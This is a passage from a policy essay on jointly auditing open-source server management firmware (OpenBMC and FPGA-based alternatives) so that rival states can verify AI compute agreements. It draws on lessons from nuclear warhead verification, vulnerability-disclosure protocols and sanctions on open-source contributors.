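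Owners of closed firmware had to wait for their vendor. Cloudflare, which runs a large network of servers, asked its server manufacturer, Quanta, to confirm that its existing firmware was safe. In October 2021, more than two and a half years after the disclosure, Eclypsium reported that a Quanta server it had tested was still vulnerable, even with the newest BMC firmware on Quanta's website, which dated from April 2019. Quanta then gave its customers a repaired version but did not publish it.

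With open firmware, an owner can do the repair. In 2024 a hobbyist replaced AMI's firmware with OpenBMC on a Gigabyte board, then ran a program on the host that tries the known backdoors, and every attempt failed. Jeffery (2024), in *OpenBMC replacing AMI AST2500 BMC fw on Gigabyte MC12-LE0*, concluded from the output that OpenBMC had disabled every backdoor the program tries. He expected Gigabyte's own flashing tool to stop working too, since it used one of them. Two states could run this program on each monitored server in front of the inspectors. The test takes minutes and would reveal whether the host state had secretly left one of these backdoors open.

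### Paths that no manual mentions

The repair worked because ASPEED had documented the paths in its guide. To close one, a programmer has to write a particular value to a particular address, and a reviewer with the guide can check that OpenBMC's source does this. If the chip had another path that ASPEED had never documented, the source would contain no line about it, and a reviewer could not tell from the source whether the path existed. The test program has the same limit, since it tries only the paths its programmers know about.

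Auditors could test the chip by reading and writing addresses that the guide leaves out. This may reveal a forgotten feature, but it can't rule out a hidden one, which might open only with the right password, as the debug serial port does. If a hidden feature required a random 128-bit number, trying every possibility at a billion a second would take about 10²² years.

Some chips contain undocumented circuits. In 2021 engineers at Oxide, an American company that designs its own servers, reported one in NXP's LPC55S69, a small processor they had chosen as a root of trust. Software could use the circuit to change the chip's supposedly permanent boot code until the next reset. NXP had intended it for fixing errors in that code. Oxide's engineers found it by reading out the boot code and disassembling it. Two states should try this with any BMC chip that allows it, but the method worked here because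 the boot code used the circuit, and it would not reveal a circuit that no code uses.

### Open controllers on programmable chips

One remedy is to replace the closed BMC chip with an FPGA, a chip whose circuits the user can configure. LibreBMC, a project of the OpenPOWER Foundation, does this with a public processor design called Microwatt. The project uses two removable BMC cards that Google developed with the company Antmicro and presented in *DC SCM compatible FPGA based open source BMC hardware platform* (2022).

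In late 2022 a team led by Jeremy Kerr, one of Pantsdown's discoverers, used LibreBMC to start and manage an IBM AC922 server. Kerr (2023) points out in *LibreBMC* that this model was the compute node of Summit and Sierra, the world's two fastest supercomputers until mid-2020. This seems to be the closest any of these open controllers has come to managing an AI server. Summit's nodes each had six NVIDIA GPUs, but Kerr describes starting and managing only one machine and reports nothing about GPUs.

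The result worked, but according to the OpenPOWER Foundation's *libreBMC*, the team had to modify the boards by hand. It bypassed a missing component, cut two traces where the design had connected a bus to the wrong pins, and covered part of a connector with insulating tape. It also bypassed the root of trust, so nothing checked the firmware's signature at start-up. Communicating with the sensors and the host to control the fans could take 60–80% of the processor's time, because software did work that a normal BMC leaves to dedicated circuits. The foundation tells users to treat the OpenBMC port as reference code, not a product.

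Because the hardware design was open, the team could find the error, work around it by cutting traces, and have the design corrected. Takken (2022), in slides for IBM, adds that owners can install hardware security fixes in the field. If someone found a path like Pantsdown in LibreBMC's circuits, the states could load a configuration without it, whereas the owner of an AST2500 can only switch the path off after each start.

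LibreBMC is less open than its publicity suggests. The Linux Foundation's *OpenPOWER Foundation to showcase LibreBMC, a fully open-source POWER-based BMC* promises open tools as well as open hardware and software, but Kerr's team needed Vivado, a closed program from the FPGA's maker, to turn the design into a configuration file. Two states would have to trust Vivado much as they would a compiler, and they would also have to trust the FPGA, which is a closed chip. A backdoor in the FPGA would be harder to target, however, because its maker doesn't know which part of the chip will handle passwords or power readings.

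Kestrel, a similar controller from Raptor Engineering, avoids the closed tool by using a Lattice FPGA and an open-source program to configure it, and can start the company's own POWER9 machines without the ASPEED chip on their boards (*Kestrel SoftBMC Project*). Pearson's *arctic tern twin FPGA modules into talos2 server* (2022) confirms that Kestrel completely bypassed the ASPEED chip in one such machine. Kestrel offers remote access, management and a screen image. However, it runs a small system called Zephyr instead of Linux, according to Talospace's *First flight of Kestrel, the FPGA OpenPOWER-based BMC* (2021), so the states could not simply move their reviewed OpenBMC image to it.

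Neither project has an obvious product for AI servers. In a 2023 announcement carried by Business Wire, Solid Silicon promised a Kestrel kit for late 2024 that would plug into many existing servers, but it is unclear whether the kit ever shipped. Work on Microwatt continues, and the Linux Foundation's *OpenPOWER Foundation and ChipFoundry Announce Winners of the Microwatt Design Challenge* (2025) reports a design competition in December 2025. The OpenPOWER Foundation (2025) says that engineers have also produced a dedicated chip design for Microwatt, using a 130-nanometre manufacturing process that the industry introduced around 2001. A dedicated chip could remove some of the FPGA's speed limits, but the states would then have to trust the factory again.

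### A replacement card made under joint supervision

The two states could have a removable BMC card made while engineers from both watched. They would agree on the drawings, buy the chips at random from ordinary stock so that no supplier knew where they would go, and take some finished cards apart for comparison. They could start from public designs like Google's.

If the card used an ordinary BMC chip, it would lose little function or speed. It could also run the reviewed OpenBMC image once someone had adapted the image to the host board. Supervision would cover everything on the card except the inside of its chips. No one appears to have made such a card for any server, including AI servers.

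Using chips from two makers would reduce this weakness. Frazelle describes RunBMC, an older card standard from Dropbox, which came with one reference card for an ASPEED chip and another for a chip from its competitor Nuvoton. If half the trays in a cluster used each maker's chip, inspectors could compare the power readings. Trays doing the same work should use about the same power, so if the ASPEED half consistently reported 20% less, inspectors would know to check those trays. The comparison would miss cheating only if both makers falsified their readings by the same amount. Using two makers would add a second board port and a second set of drivers to review.

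### Controllers with less to inspect

Oxide replaced the BMC in its servers with a much simpler service processor, a microcontroller with 2 MB of flash memory, compared with the 64 MiB main flash chip on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin board. It runs Hubris, a small open-source operating system that Oxide wrote. Developers fix the list of programs when they build the image, and nothing can start another program afterwards. If the image came from 100,000 lines of source, which is only a guess, one person could read them all in 500 hours at the speed assumed earlier, against an estimated 20,000 hours for OpenBMC.

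Oxide's simple design leaves out functions that many operators rely on. Its service processor controls power, cooling and start-up and provides a text console, but it has no remote video screen, virtual USB drive or Redfish server. Operators manage the rack through Oxide's own software. For a monitored AI server, these omissions might be welcome, since each missing function is one less way for an attacker to get in. Speed is hardly a problem, because reading sensors and switching power takes little computation.

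The microcontroller is still a closed chip, like the root of trust with the undocumented circuit. Oxide could make the change because it designed the server board, firmware and management software together. Its original servers have AMD processors and no GPUs, and there seems to be no published case of its service processor managing an AI server. NVIDIA or another vendor would have to design a board around the service processor.

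### Cutting or filtering the BMC's network link

The states can also accept that the chip may be untrustworthy and limit which systems it can connect to. This is the only remedy here that operators already use on AI servers, where BMCs commonly have a separate management network. It doesn't slow computation, because the data for AI work travels over other links.

The most extreme option is to unplug the management cable. The BMC keeps running the fans, but a remote intruder can no longer use the cable to send a shutdown command, and the BMC can no longer use it to send data out. The operator also loses remote restarts, updates and the power readings that an inspecting state wants. Someone has to walk to every server that hangs, which is a serious burden in a cluster of 10,000.

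Even then, the BMC may be able to send messages by other routes. It could use the shared port, and Moore describes an internal network link between the BMC and the host that needs no switch or cable. Software on the host could forward the BMC's messages over this link, so the states would have to disable it as well. They would also have to disable the IPMI channel inside the server, which Moore notes that companies renting out whole servers already do.

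To preserve more functions, the two states could place a small, jointly built computer between the BMCs and the rest of the network as a filter. It might let the operator switch servers on and off, let inspectors read power and temperature, and block everything else. The filter would have to decrypt each Redfish request to identify the requested action, so it would hold powerful credentials and need its own audit. There seems to be no public example of such a jointly controlled filter at an AI data centre.

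Permitted messages can still carry secrets. Suppose the BMC reports one temperature every minute, to a hundredth of a degree, and a hidden function controls the last two digits. The two digits have 100 possible values, so each report can carry about 6.6 bits of information. A 256-bit encryption key, perhaps copied from the host's memory, would leak in 39 minutes. If the filter rounded temperatures to whole degrees and released one average an hour, the key would leak much more slowly.

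Isolation does not stop a function that switches the server off on a set date, because such a function needs no message from outside. The filter also lets false power readings through, but the inspecting state could compare them with a separate power meter on the cable that feeds the rack.

### Is open firmware worth having on a closed chip?

A sceptic can argue that the measures described so far are useless if the chip maker is dishonest, because the chip runs the reviewed code, checks the signatures and may sign the attestation report. Pantsdown supports this argument, since it gave control of the BMC to anyone with full rights on the host, however carefully the firmware was written. A government could ask a chip maker to add another such path and leave it out of the manual.

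However, cheating is much easier in firmware than in hardware. A vendor can write a rigged firmware image in a week, send it to a single data centre and replace it with a clean one before an inspection. A rigged circuit takes months to design and manufacture. It also ends up in thousands of chips that the vendor can't recall without attracting attention, and any laboratory that opens one of them years later may find it.

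A circuit also has to work with software its designers have never seen. To understate power draw, it would have to pick out the power readings from all the numbers passing through the chip, on boards with different sensors and firmware that changes every few months. But the circuit can be simple if software elsewhere does the rest. Pantsdown's bridges only read and wrote memory, and a program on the host server controlled what they read and wrote. In a monitored data centre, the host state could run that program.

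Much depends on who could influence the chip's maker. If neither government can, open firmware removes the easiest ways to cheat and leaves difficult ones, which seems well worth 20,000 hours of reading code. If the host state could direct the maker, the inspecting state should treat BMC readings as unproven and rely on its own meters. If the inspecting state could direct the maker, the host state should isolate the BMCs and keep a way to restore power by hand.

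Open firmware is useful even in the bad cases because it makes the chip's behaviour easier to judge. If the BMC sends a message that the agreed source code could not have produced, the states have a reason to take the server out of service and open the chip.

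## Running a joint audit between rival states

Open firmware can reassure two rival states only if they keep checking it for as long as their agreement lasts. No pair of governments appears to have done this with BMCs. The most relevant sources are recent proposals for verifying AI agreements and three decades of work on equipment for inspecting nuclear warheads.

### What AI verification proposals ask of firmware

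*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) describes six largely independent ways to check rules on large-scale AI computing, meaning thousands of AI chips running for months. The RAND working paper draws on existing research and 18 expert interviews, and had not yet been formally peer reviewed. Three of the methods are technical: security features inside AI chips, devices that record a sample of the data passing between chips, and sensors for things like power draw. The others rely on whistleblowers, staff interviews and national intelligence agencies.

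Any technical method can fail if someone tampers with the software or hardware beneath it. Baker and colleagues therefore want each layer to go through four steps. The designer discloses how the layer works, inspectors confirm that the disclosed design is the real one, experts search it for vulnerabilities, and someone patches or works around what they find. Their table of layers covers applications, operating systems, hypervisors (programs that keep several operating systems apart on one machine), firmware and hardware, but has no row for BMCs.

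Several of these firmware problems also apply to a BMC. A designer whom the inspecting state distrusts may still hold the key for signing updates, so the states need a way to revoke it. Malicious firmware may hide changes from its own reports, so inspectors may have to examine the memory that stores the first boot stage. The approved firmware also has to stay in place between checks. One suggestion is to send queries at random times and require a fast answer, though this may not work if the machine has no outside connection.

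The inspecting state also needs correct hashes to compare with a device's report. Baker and colleagues suggest that, if it distrusts a chip's designer, both sides emulate a compliant start-up together in a protected area of a processor, so that neither exposes private code. OpenBMC makes the correct hashes much easier to obtain, because each state can calculate them from its own build.

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which studies the dangers of advanced AI, has also worked on verification. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) explains that it helps to know where AI chips are, how their owners use them and what the resulting AI systems can do. The longer work behind it, *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2025), considers a firmware update that would limit chips to approved functions, for example by blocking any training run spread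 over more than 16 GPUs. The chips would also have to refuse older firmware, or their owner could reinstall it.

*Verification for International AI Governance* (Harack, Trager and colleagues, 2025) examines several possible agreements. IAPS, whose staff contributed to the paper, notes in its summary of the same name that the paper deliberately makes pessimistic technical and political assumptions. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, where Harack works, describes the ideal as showing one party that another follows the rules while keeping both parties' most important secrets safe. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) extends this to companies' secrets.

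The case for auditing the BMC is an inference, since none of these demands mentions it. The case is strongest for the firmware restrictions that Scher and Thiergart describe. In NVIDIA's GB200 rack, the firmware bundle for the hardware management controller includes the GPU firmware, so whoever controls the management plane may be able to interfere with the restrictions. The case is weaker for power readings. Baker and colleagues want to measure power with dedicated sensors, and if the states install those, the BMC's own readings become a cross-check. An audit might then matter more to the host state, which still faces the risk of remote shutdown and espionage.

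### Measuring a warhead without revealing its design

*Mapping IAEA Verification Tools to International AI Governance* (Krawec, 2026) examines the methods of the International Atomic Energy Agency, the UN's nuclear watchdog, one by one for lessons about AI. For BMCs, a closer comparison is equipment for confirming that a warhead is real before its owner dismantles it, because both sides have to trust the same electronics.

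Inspectors can identify a warhead by its radiation, but a detailed measurement would reveal its design. An information barrier is a device that takes the measurement, hides the details and displays only a pass or a fail. The host must be sure that the device leaks nothing, which specialists call certification, and the inspectors must be sure that the result is true, which is called authentication. According to the US agency responsible for nuclear weapons, authentication includes confirming that nobody has altered, removed or replaced the equipment (NNSA, 2017).

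These two requirements conflict. Inspectors want to open the device after using it, but by then it has processed secret data and the host doesn't want to let it go. According to Princeton Engineering's *Pac-Man-era microchip could help gobble up nuclear warheads* (2019), Russian inspectors visiting the United States in the early 2000s saw a green light that was meant to confirm that weapon components were real, and one of them remarked that it proved only that the Americans had a green LED and a battery.

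*Vintage electronics for trusted radiation measurements and verified dismantlement of nuclear weapons* (Kütt and Glaser, 2019) found that after almost thirty years of research, nobody had produced an information barrier that both sides would accept. Most designers had aimed for simplicity but had not achieved it. One American system used four computers to collect data and a fifth to combine it. Its successor needed only one computer for the measurements, but that computer still ran a full operating system, Windows XP.

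In a BMC audit, the host state likewise wants to certify that the firmware can't send out data or receive commands from abroad, and the inspecting state wants to authenticate the readings and the hashes. OpenBMC is far more complicated than a radiation detector, so the difficulties with those simpler devices will probably be greater here.

### What the joint exercises found

The United States and Britain began working together on warhead verification in 2000, and they had trouble even though they are close allies with a legal agreement for exchanging nuclear secrets. NNSA describes a 2002 practice visit to a British weapons site where minor issues grew into disagreement and mistrust before the teams began to compromise. The Federation of American Scientists' *Human Factors in Verifying Warhead Dismantlement* recounts that in a longer exercise in 2010 and 2011, the monitoring team hadn't expected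 to have to justify its authentication tasks, and friction followed.

Their experts met again in 2014 to consider what had worked. They came to favour developing equipment jointly, so that the design accounts for both certification and authentication from the start. The two countries then began building a radiation monitor this way.

Britain and Norway had tried joint development earlier, in a project that began in 2007. It was the first of its kind between a state with nuclear weapons and a state without them. According to Hoibraten (2011), they agreed on a design that used simple commercial parts, and each country built one prototype. The UK-Norway Initiative (2010) reports that the teams first field-tested the two devices in June 2009, at a mock dismantlement site in Norway. The countries had swapped roles, with Norway playing the nuclear power and Britain the inspector.

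*The United Kingdom-Norway Initiative* (2015), by the governments of Norway and the United Kingdom, describes how the two countries developed the device further. They wrote its software once in Ada, a high-level language, and once in assembly code, which is much closer to the processor's own instructions, to find out which version the parties could authenticate more easily. Assembly code needs a simpler translator than the compiler Ada requires, so it leaves the parties with less software that they have to trust. The device worked when the team tried it on real plutonium in Scotland in 2012, but both governments still called it a research tool.

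The 2010 exercise, which Britain hosted at one of its weapons sites, went less smoothly. For security reasons the host supplied and operated the equipment, though the UK government (2012) records that it agreed to random selection and a confirmatory inspection. The Norwegian inspectors got no plans of the building and could not learn how the warhead containers were made. Without this information, they couldn't judge whether their seals would work or whether the host could fool the radiation detector. The host's ambiguous description of the facility caused further trouble, and the inspectors left without a workable inspection strategy.

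Norway and the United Kingdom concluded that the parties should settle terms and procedures well before any visit, and that inspectors need several visits to learn how a site works. Both lessons apply to data centres. For example, one engineer might include the hardware management controller in "BMC firmware" while another might not. An inspector who first learns about that controller on the day of a visit will probably have brought the wrong list of hashes.

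The project also distinguished trust, a belief about another party's intentions, from confidence, a judgement based on evidence. Rivals that have very little trust in each other can still build confidence, and an audit of OpenBMC would have to do so without relying on trust.

### Processors from the 1970s

Kütt and Glaser tried to make the hardware itself easier to trust by building an information barrier with an Apple IIe, a home computer whose MOS 6502 processor dates from the 1970s. The processor has 4,237 transistors, compared with billions in a modern one, and enthusiasts have mapped its whole circuit from photographs. It is also hard to believe that anyone at the time hid a backdoor in it to defeat a warhead inspection decades later.

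The device compares the radiation of an item with a template, a stored measurement of an item known to be genuine. It records 262,144 gamma rays, which takes two or three minutes at the expected rate, and sorts them by energy into 12 groups. It then calculates:

χ² = Σ (*Mᵢ* − *Tᵢ*)² / *Tᵢ*

Here *Mᵢ* is the number of gamma rays measured in group *i*, and *Tᵢ* is the number in the template. If the template has 400 in a group and the new measurement has 420, that group adds 20² / 400, or 1, to the total. A large total means the item differs from the template. Kütt and Glaser measured a cobalt source 150 times and the same source with a little caesium added another 150 times, and the two sets of results were clearly separate. They used laboratory sources, not warheads, and chose the pass mark arbitrarily, since real parties would have to negotiate it.

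The software takes up about 4,000 bytes. The main flash chip on NVIDIA's Vera Rubin board holds more than 16,000 times as much, and a processor like the 6502 could not run OpenBMC. A BMC chip from before any AI agreement would be less likely to have a targeted backdoor, but ASPEED's older chips have the Pantsdown paths, so an old chip is not an obvious answer either.

The idea is better suited to a separate power meter, which only has to take readings, average them and display a number. A very simple processor could do this. The states could reserve their simplest and best-understood electronics for the meter that checks the BMC, and accept that the BMC will remain complicated.

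### Choosing units at random

Random selection lets inspectors gain confidence in a device that nobody may open after use. As *Random selection as a confidence building tool* explains, the host presents several supposedly identical copies. The inspectors pick one at random for the measurement and take others home to dismantle in private. The copies they dismantle have never been near a warhead, so they hold no secrets. If the inspectors find no tampering in those copies, there is probably none in the one used for the measurement.

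Suppose the host presents ten devices, and the inspectors choose one to use and three to dismantle. The host has to decide how many to rig before it knows their choices.

| Rigged devices out of ten | A rigged device is in use and the inspectors find nothing | The inspectors find a rigged device |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 30% |
| 2 | 13% | 53% |
| 3 | 13% | 71% |
| 5 | 6% | 92% |
| 10 | 0% | 100% |

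The host's best chance of success is about 13%, and trying for it carries a more than 50% risk of getting caught. In the remaining cases, the rigged devices are neither used nor noticed. These estimates assume that the inspectors would recognise a rigged device when they opened one, which is doubtful if the change is inside a chip.

The method fits removable BMC cards fairly well. A supplier could deliver a few hundred more cards than the data centre needs, and each state could dismantle a sample before anyone installs the rest. The host state should draw its own sample because it may suspect that the inspecting state has tampered with the cards. Baker and colleagues propose a similar process for monitoring devices, in which both sides vet the design and the monitored state takes apart a random sample.

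It works poorly for complete AI servers, which cost too much to destroy in large numbers and contain the host's data once they have been running. Two servers of the same model may also differ in their identity records and settings. Selection on the day of delivery also can't reveal later changes. A warhead inspection may last a few days, but a BMC stays in the host state's building for years, so the states would still need seals, fresh samples and flash readings.

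### A procedure for the life of the agreement

An agreement on 10,000 servers might work as follows. The times are invented, except for the review period, which is based on the earlier estimate that 25 people could complete both states' readings of the code in a year.

1. **Declare.** The host state lists every model of management controller, with the firmware package and hash for each. Both states agree on a glossary.
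2. **Freeze.** They choose a commit for every repository. Each state stores its own copy of the source, the downloaded archives and the compilers.
3. **Review.** Over twelve months, each state's team reads the code and tests it. Flaws go through the exchange described below.
4. **Build.** Both states build the image and compare hashes. They sign it once the hashes match and neither has an open objection.
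5. **Install.** The host state first updates one rack and runs it for a month beside an unchanged rack. Inspectors compare power readings, network traffic and response times. The host state then updates the others in groups, so that a faulty image can't stop the whole cluster.
6. **Maintain.** Every later change goes through one of the routes in the table below.
7. **Retire.** When a server leaves the agreement, inspectors read its flash chip a last time and remove its key from their list. Otherwise the host state could use the old BMC to answer challenges meant for another machine.

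The frozen code will be a year old by the time the first image is ready, so the states should keep adding security fixes during the review, but no new features. If upstream publishes two relevant fixes a month and each changes 50 lines, that makes 1,200 lines in a year. One person could read them in six hours at the speed assumed earlier, but testing the fixes and getting two governments to approve them would take much longer.

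| Change | Who can install it | Review |
|---|---|---|
| Urgent fix for a flaw that attackers could use now | Host state alone | Source to the inspecting state within a day; joint review within 14 days |
| Ordinary fix | Host state, after both sign | Up to 30 days |
| New OpenBMC version | Host state, after both sign | Once a year, with all changes since the last version |
| New board or controller | Nobody, until both states have reviewed its code | As long as it takes |

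The urgent route uses something like the emergency key discussed earlier. It needs limits, because otherwise a host state could declare one emergency after another. If each emergency image may run for 14 days and the host state uses the route four times a year, its servers can spend 56 days a year, or about 15% of the time, running code that the other side hasn't approved. The agreement should cap the total number of days per year as well as the length of each use. It should also require an emergency image to change only what the urgent fix needs, since a twelve-line change is much easier to judge than a new release.

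The states would be wise to practise first on a few servers that do no sensitive work. Baker and colleagues likewise recommend that verification technology in general go through pilot projects, then attacks by top security experts, and only then large-scale manufacture. They found that as of early 2025 most of the problems they list had received little or no work.

### Each side learns how to attack the other

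A careful review of OpenBMC would give both governments a list of ways to break into servers. Many products run the same code, so a flaw that one team finds in the monitored image may also exist on servers in the other state's ministries and cloud companies, and in countries outside the agreement. If the team reports the flaw, its rival can exploit it until everyone has installed the fix. If the team stays silent, it can exploit the flaw itself, but its own servers remain open to anyone else who finds it.

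Governments do keep such flaws secret. The United States has a formal process for deciding whether its agencies tell a vendor about a vulnerability or hold it back for intelligence work. In China, rules in force since September 2021 require makers of network products to report vulnerabilities to the industry ministry within two days. The rules also forbid sharing unpublished vulnerabilities with foreign organisations other than the product's maker, so a Chinese team would probably need an exemption to take part in a joint audit.

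The states can at least stop one side from deciding what to reveal after seeing the other's list. Each team writes down its findings, adds random text so that nobody can guess the contents, and sends the other side a hash of the document. After both have received a hash, they exchange the documents, and each side can use the hash to check that the other's list hasn't changed.

A small example shows why this matters. Suppose team A finds 60 flaws and team B finds 50, and 30 of them are the same. If every flaw is equally easy to find and the teams work independently, they can estimate the total:

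total ≈ (A's findings × B's findings) / shared findings = 60 × 50 / 30 = 100

Together, A and B have found 80 of an estimated 100 flaws, so about 20 remain. If B can read A's list first, it can report only the 30 flaws that A already has and keep its other 20 secret. The estimate then becomes 60 × 30 / 30, or 60, and no flaws seem to remain beyond those A has found. If B has to commit to its list before seeing A's, it can't know which of its findings A has missed. If it hides ten at random, it reports 40 flaws, of which about 24 are also on A's list. The estimate is still 100, but the two lists now cover only about 76 flaws, so A knows that about 24 are missing from them.

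A can't tell whether B is hiding those 24 flaws or nobody has found them. The estimate will also usually be too low, because both teams find the same easy flaws, as runZero's eight AI models did.

Fixes should reach every OpenBMC user at about the same time, which means working with the project's private security team and the vendors. That coordination keeps the flaw secret for weeks, while two rival governments know about it and could exploit it. A short fixed deadline, perhaps 30 days, would limit this danger. The slow response to Pantsdown suggests that some operators won't be ready by then, but a longer delay would mainly help the two intelligence services.

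Even without goodwill, each state has a reason to report the flaws it finds. Both teams read the same code, increasingly with similar AI tools, so a state that hides a flaw has to expect its rival to find it too. This reason applies mainly to flaws that are easy to find, and gives states little incentive to report the hard ones, which are worth the most to an intelligence agency.

### What inspectors might learn about the host

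A BMC can expose much that the host state would rather keep private. The writable part of its flash memory may hold passwords, network addresses and logs of when each server started and stopped. An inspector with too many rights could use the console link to see what an operator is typing. Power readings also reveal something about the work the servers are doing. Baker and colleagues mention that measurements like power draw may be enough to tell AI development from everyday use, which one state might want to verify while its rival wants to hide the details.

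The states can reduce what the readings reveal by limiting how often inspectors get them and how precise they are. They should put both limits in writing as numbers, since a vague promise of "aggregate data" would lead to a dispute on the first visit. Baker and colleagues also suggest physically limiting how much data a monitoring device can send.

Settings are more difficult. Inspectors have to check them, because a changed scale factor could falsify every power reading, but the same part of the flash memory may contain the administrator's password. A small, jointly built reader could help by acting as an information barrier. It would copy the whole chip, compare the firmware with the approved hash and the settings with an agreed list, and display only a pass or the name of the file that failed. It would ignore fields that the states had marked as private, such as passwords, provided each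 had a fixed maximum length.

Such a reader should be easier to trust than one for warheads, because the approved OpenBMC image is not secret. Kütt and Glaser call the secrecy of the template a fundamental disadvantage of their approach to warheads. Inspectors could also test the reader before and after every use, with one chip that should pass and another that they had altered themselves. A green light would then be better evidence that a chip holds the approved image, though a reader that could recognise the test chips might still give false results on others.

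Hashing the firmware would not need much computing power. If a 6502 running at 1 MHz could hash 1,000 bytes a second, which is only a guess, it would take almost 19 hours to hash a 64 MiB chip. The UK–Norway device used a modern 8-bit microcontroller running at 16 MHz, which would take a little over an hour if hashing speed depended only on clock speed.

The two states might prefer a third party to do the inspecting. Baker and colleagues note that a host may trust such a body more, but that it would take longer to set up and would lack access to a major state's intelligence. For BMCs, each state could review and build the firmware at home, and the third party would only read chips and compare hashes inside the data centre, which requires careful technicians but no national secrets.

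### Sanctions and membership of open-source projects

In October 2024, Greg Kroah-Hartman, one of the most senior Linux kernel developers, removed about a dozen people from the kernel's list of maintainers. Most had Russian email addresses. He gave only "various compliance requirements" as the reason and said they could return if they provided sufficient documentation. Linus Torvalds, who created Linux, refused to reverse the decision. James Bottomley, another senior developer, then explained that, according to legal advice, people who worked for companies under certain US sanctions could no longer be on the list.

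Because of sanctions, the Russian developers suddenly lost their official role, without a public hearing. But their code stayed in the kernel, and anyone in Russia could still download, change and use the whole kernel. The case is directly relevant to OpenBMC because every OpenBMC image includes the kernel.

OpenBMC could face the same pressure, because the American company that owns its trademarks has to obey US sanctions regardless of the charter's terms on equal access. The project's code includes board support from YADRO, a Russian server maker. It is unclear whether any OpenBMC contributor has lost a role because of sanctions.

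Chinese companies have also taken part. Besides ByteDance's server, the upstream code supports several machines from Inspur, one of China's largest server makers. The United States put Inspur on its export blacklist in March 2023. This list works differently from the sanctions behind the Linux removals. It restricts what companies may supply to Inspur, but US export rules generally don't cover source code that anyone can download, so Inspur's engineers can probably still read and contribute to public code. Private work, including the confidential handling of security flaws, is riskier.

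Two rival states could keep a joint fork, with a full copy in each country and perhaps a third on neutral ground, because they shouldn't rely on equal standing in the upstream project. The Apache and GPL licences allow this. A commit's hash depends on the files and on the whole history before it, so the states can confirm that their copies are identical by comparing hashes, even if one of them loses access to the website that hosts the project.

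If the states forked OpenBMC, they would have to bring in upstream fixes themselves, and a sanctioned state might hear about serious flaws later than its rival. The agreement could require the better-informed state to pass on what it learns, but the upstream security team may not permit that. It would be better to settle this with the project beforehand, and to ask the US government for a written exemption for audit work. Without one, American engineers might be breaking the law by discussing a patch with their counterparts.

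### What China asked of Nvidia

On 31 July 2025, the Cyberspace Administration of China, the country's internet regulator, summoned Nvidia over alleged backdoors in the H20, an AI chip Nvidia had designed for the Chinese market under US export limits. The regulator told Nvidia to explain the risks and submit supporting documents. It pointed to American lawmakers who wanted exported AI chips to report their location, and claimed that US experts had said Nvidia's technology for tracking chips and shutting them down remotely was mature. It published no technical evidence of a backdoor.

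Nvidia replied that its chips have no backdoors that would let anyone access or control them remotely. A few days later its chief security officer, David Reber, argued that such features would help hackers and damage trust in American technology. He compared them to the Clipper chip, encryption hardware with built-in access for the authorities that the US government promoted in the 1990s. That plan failed after researchers found flaws in it. Reber accepted optional software that lets owners monitor their own machines, but rejected hidden controls that they can't switch off.

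This is a sensible argument against building backdoors, but it couldn't show that the H20 had none. The *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper, had already demanded "convincing security proofs" from the company. Neither the newspaper nor the regulator said publicly what would count as proof. Nvidia could have offered source code, supervised builds or chips for dismantling, and China could still have found each insufficient. Buyers and sellers need to agree on the test before anyone makes an accusation.

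China may also have had other motives, such as encouraging its companies to buy Chinese chips. A joint audit can't satisfy a government that is determined to object, but it can make that determination easier to see. Once a state has agreed to a procedure and its own engineers have obtained matching hashes, it has to name the step it objects to.

An audit of OpenBMC would have answered only part of China's question, which concerned the GPU and its closed firmware. But it would have covered the BMC's power-off command, a remote shutdown function that certainly exists. Nvidia's denial was about its chips, so a Chinese buyer would still have needed to know who could send that command.
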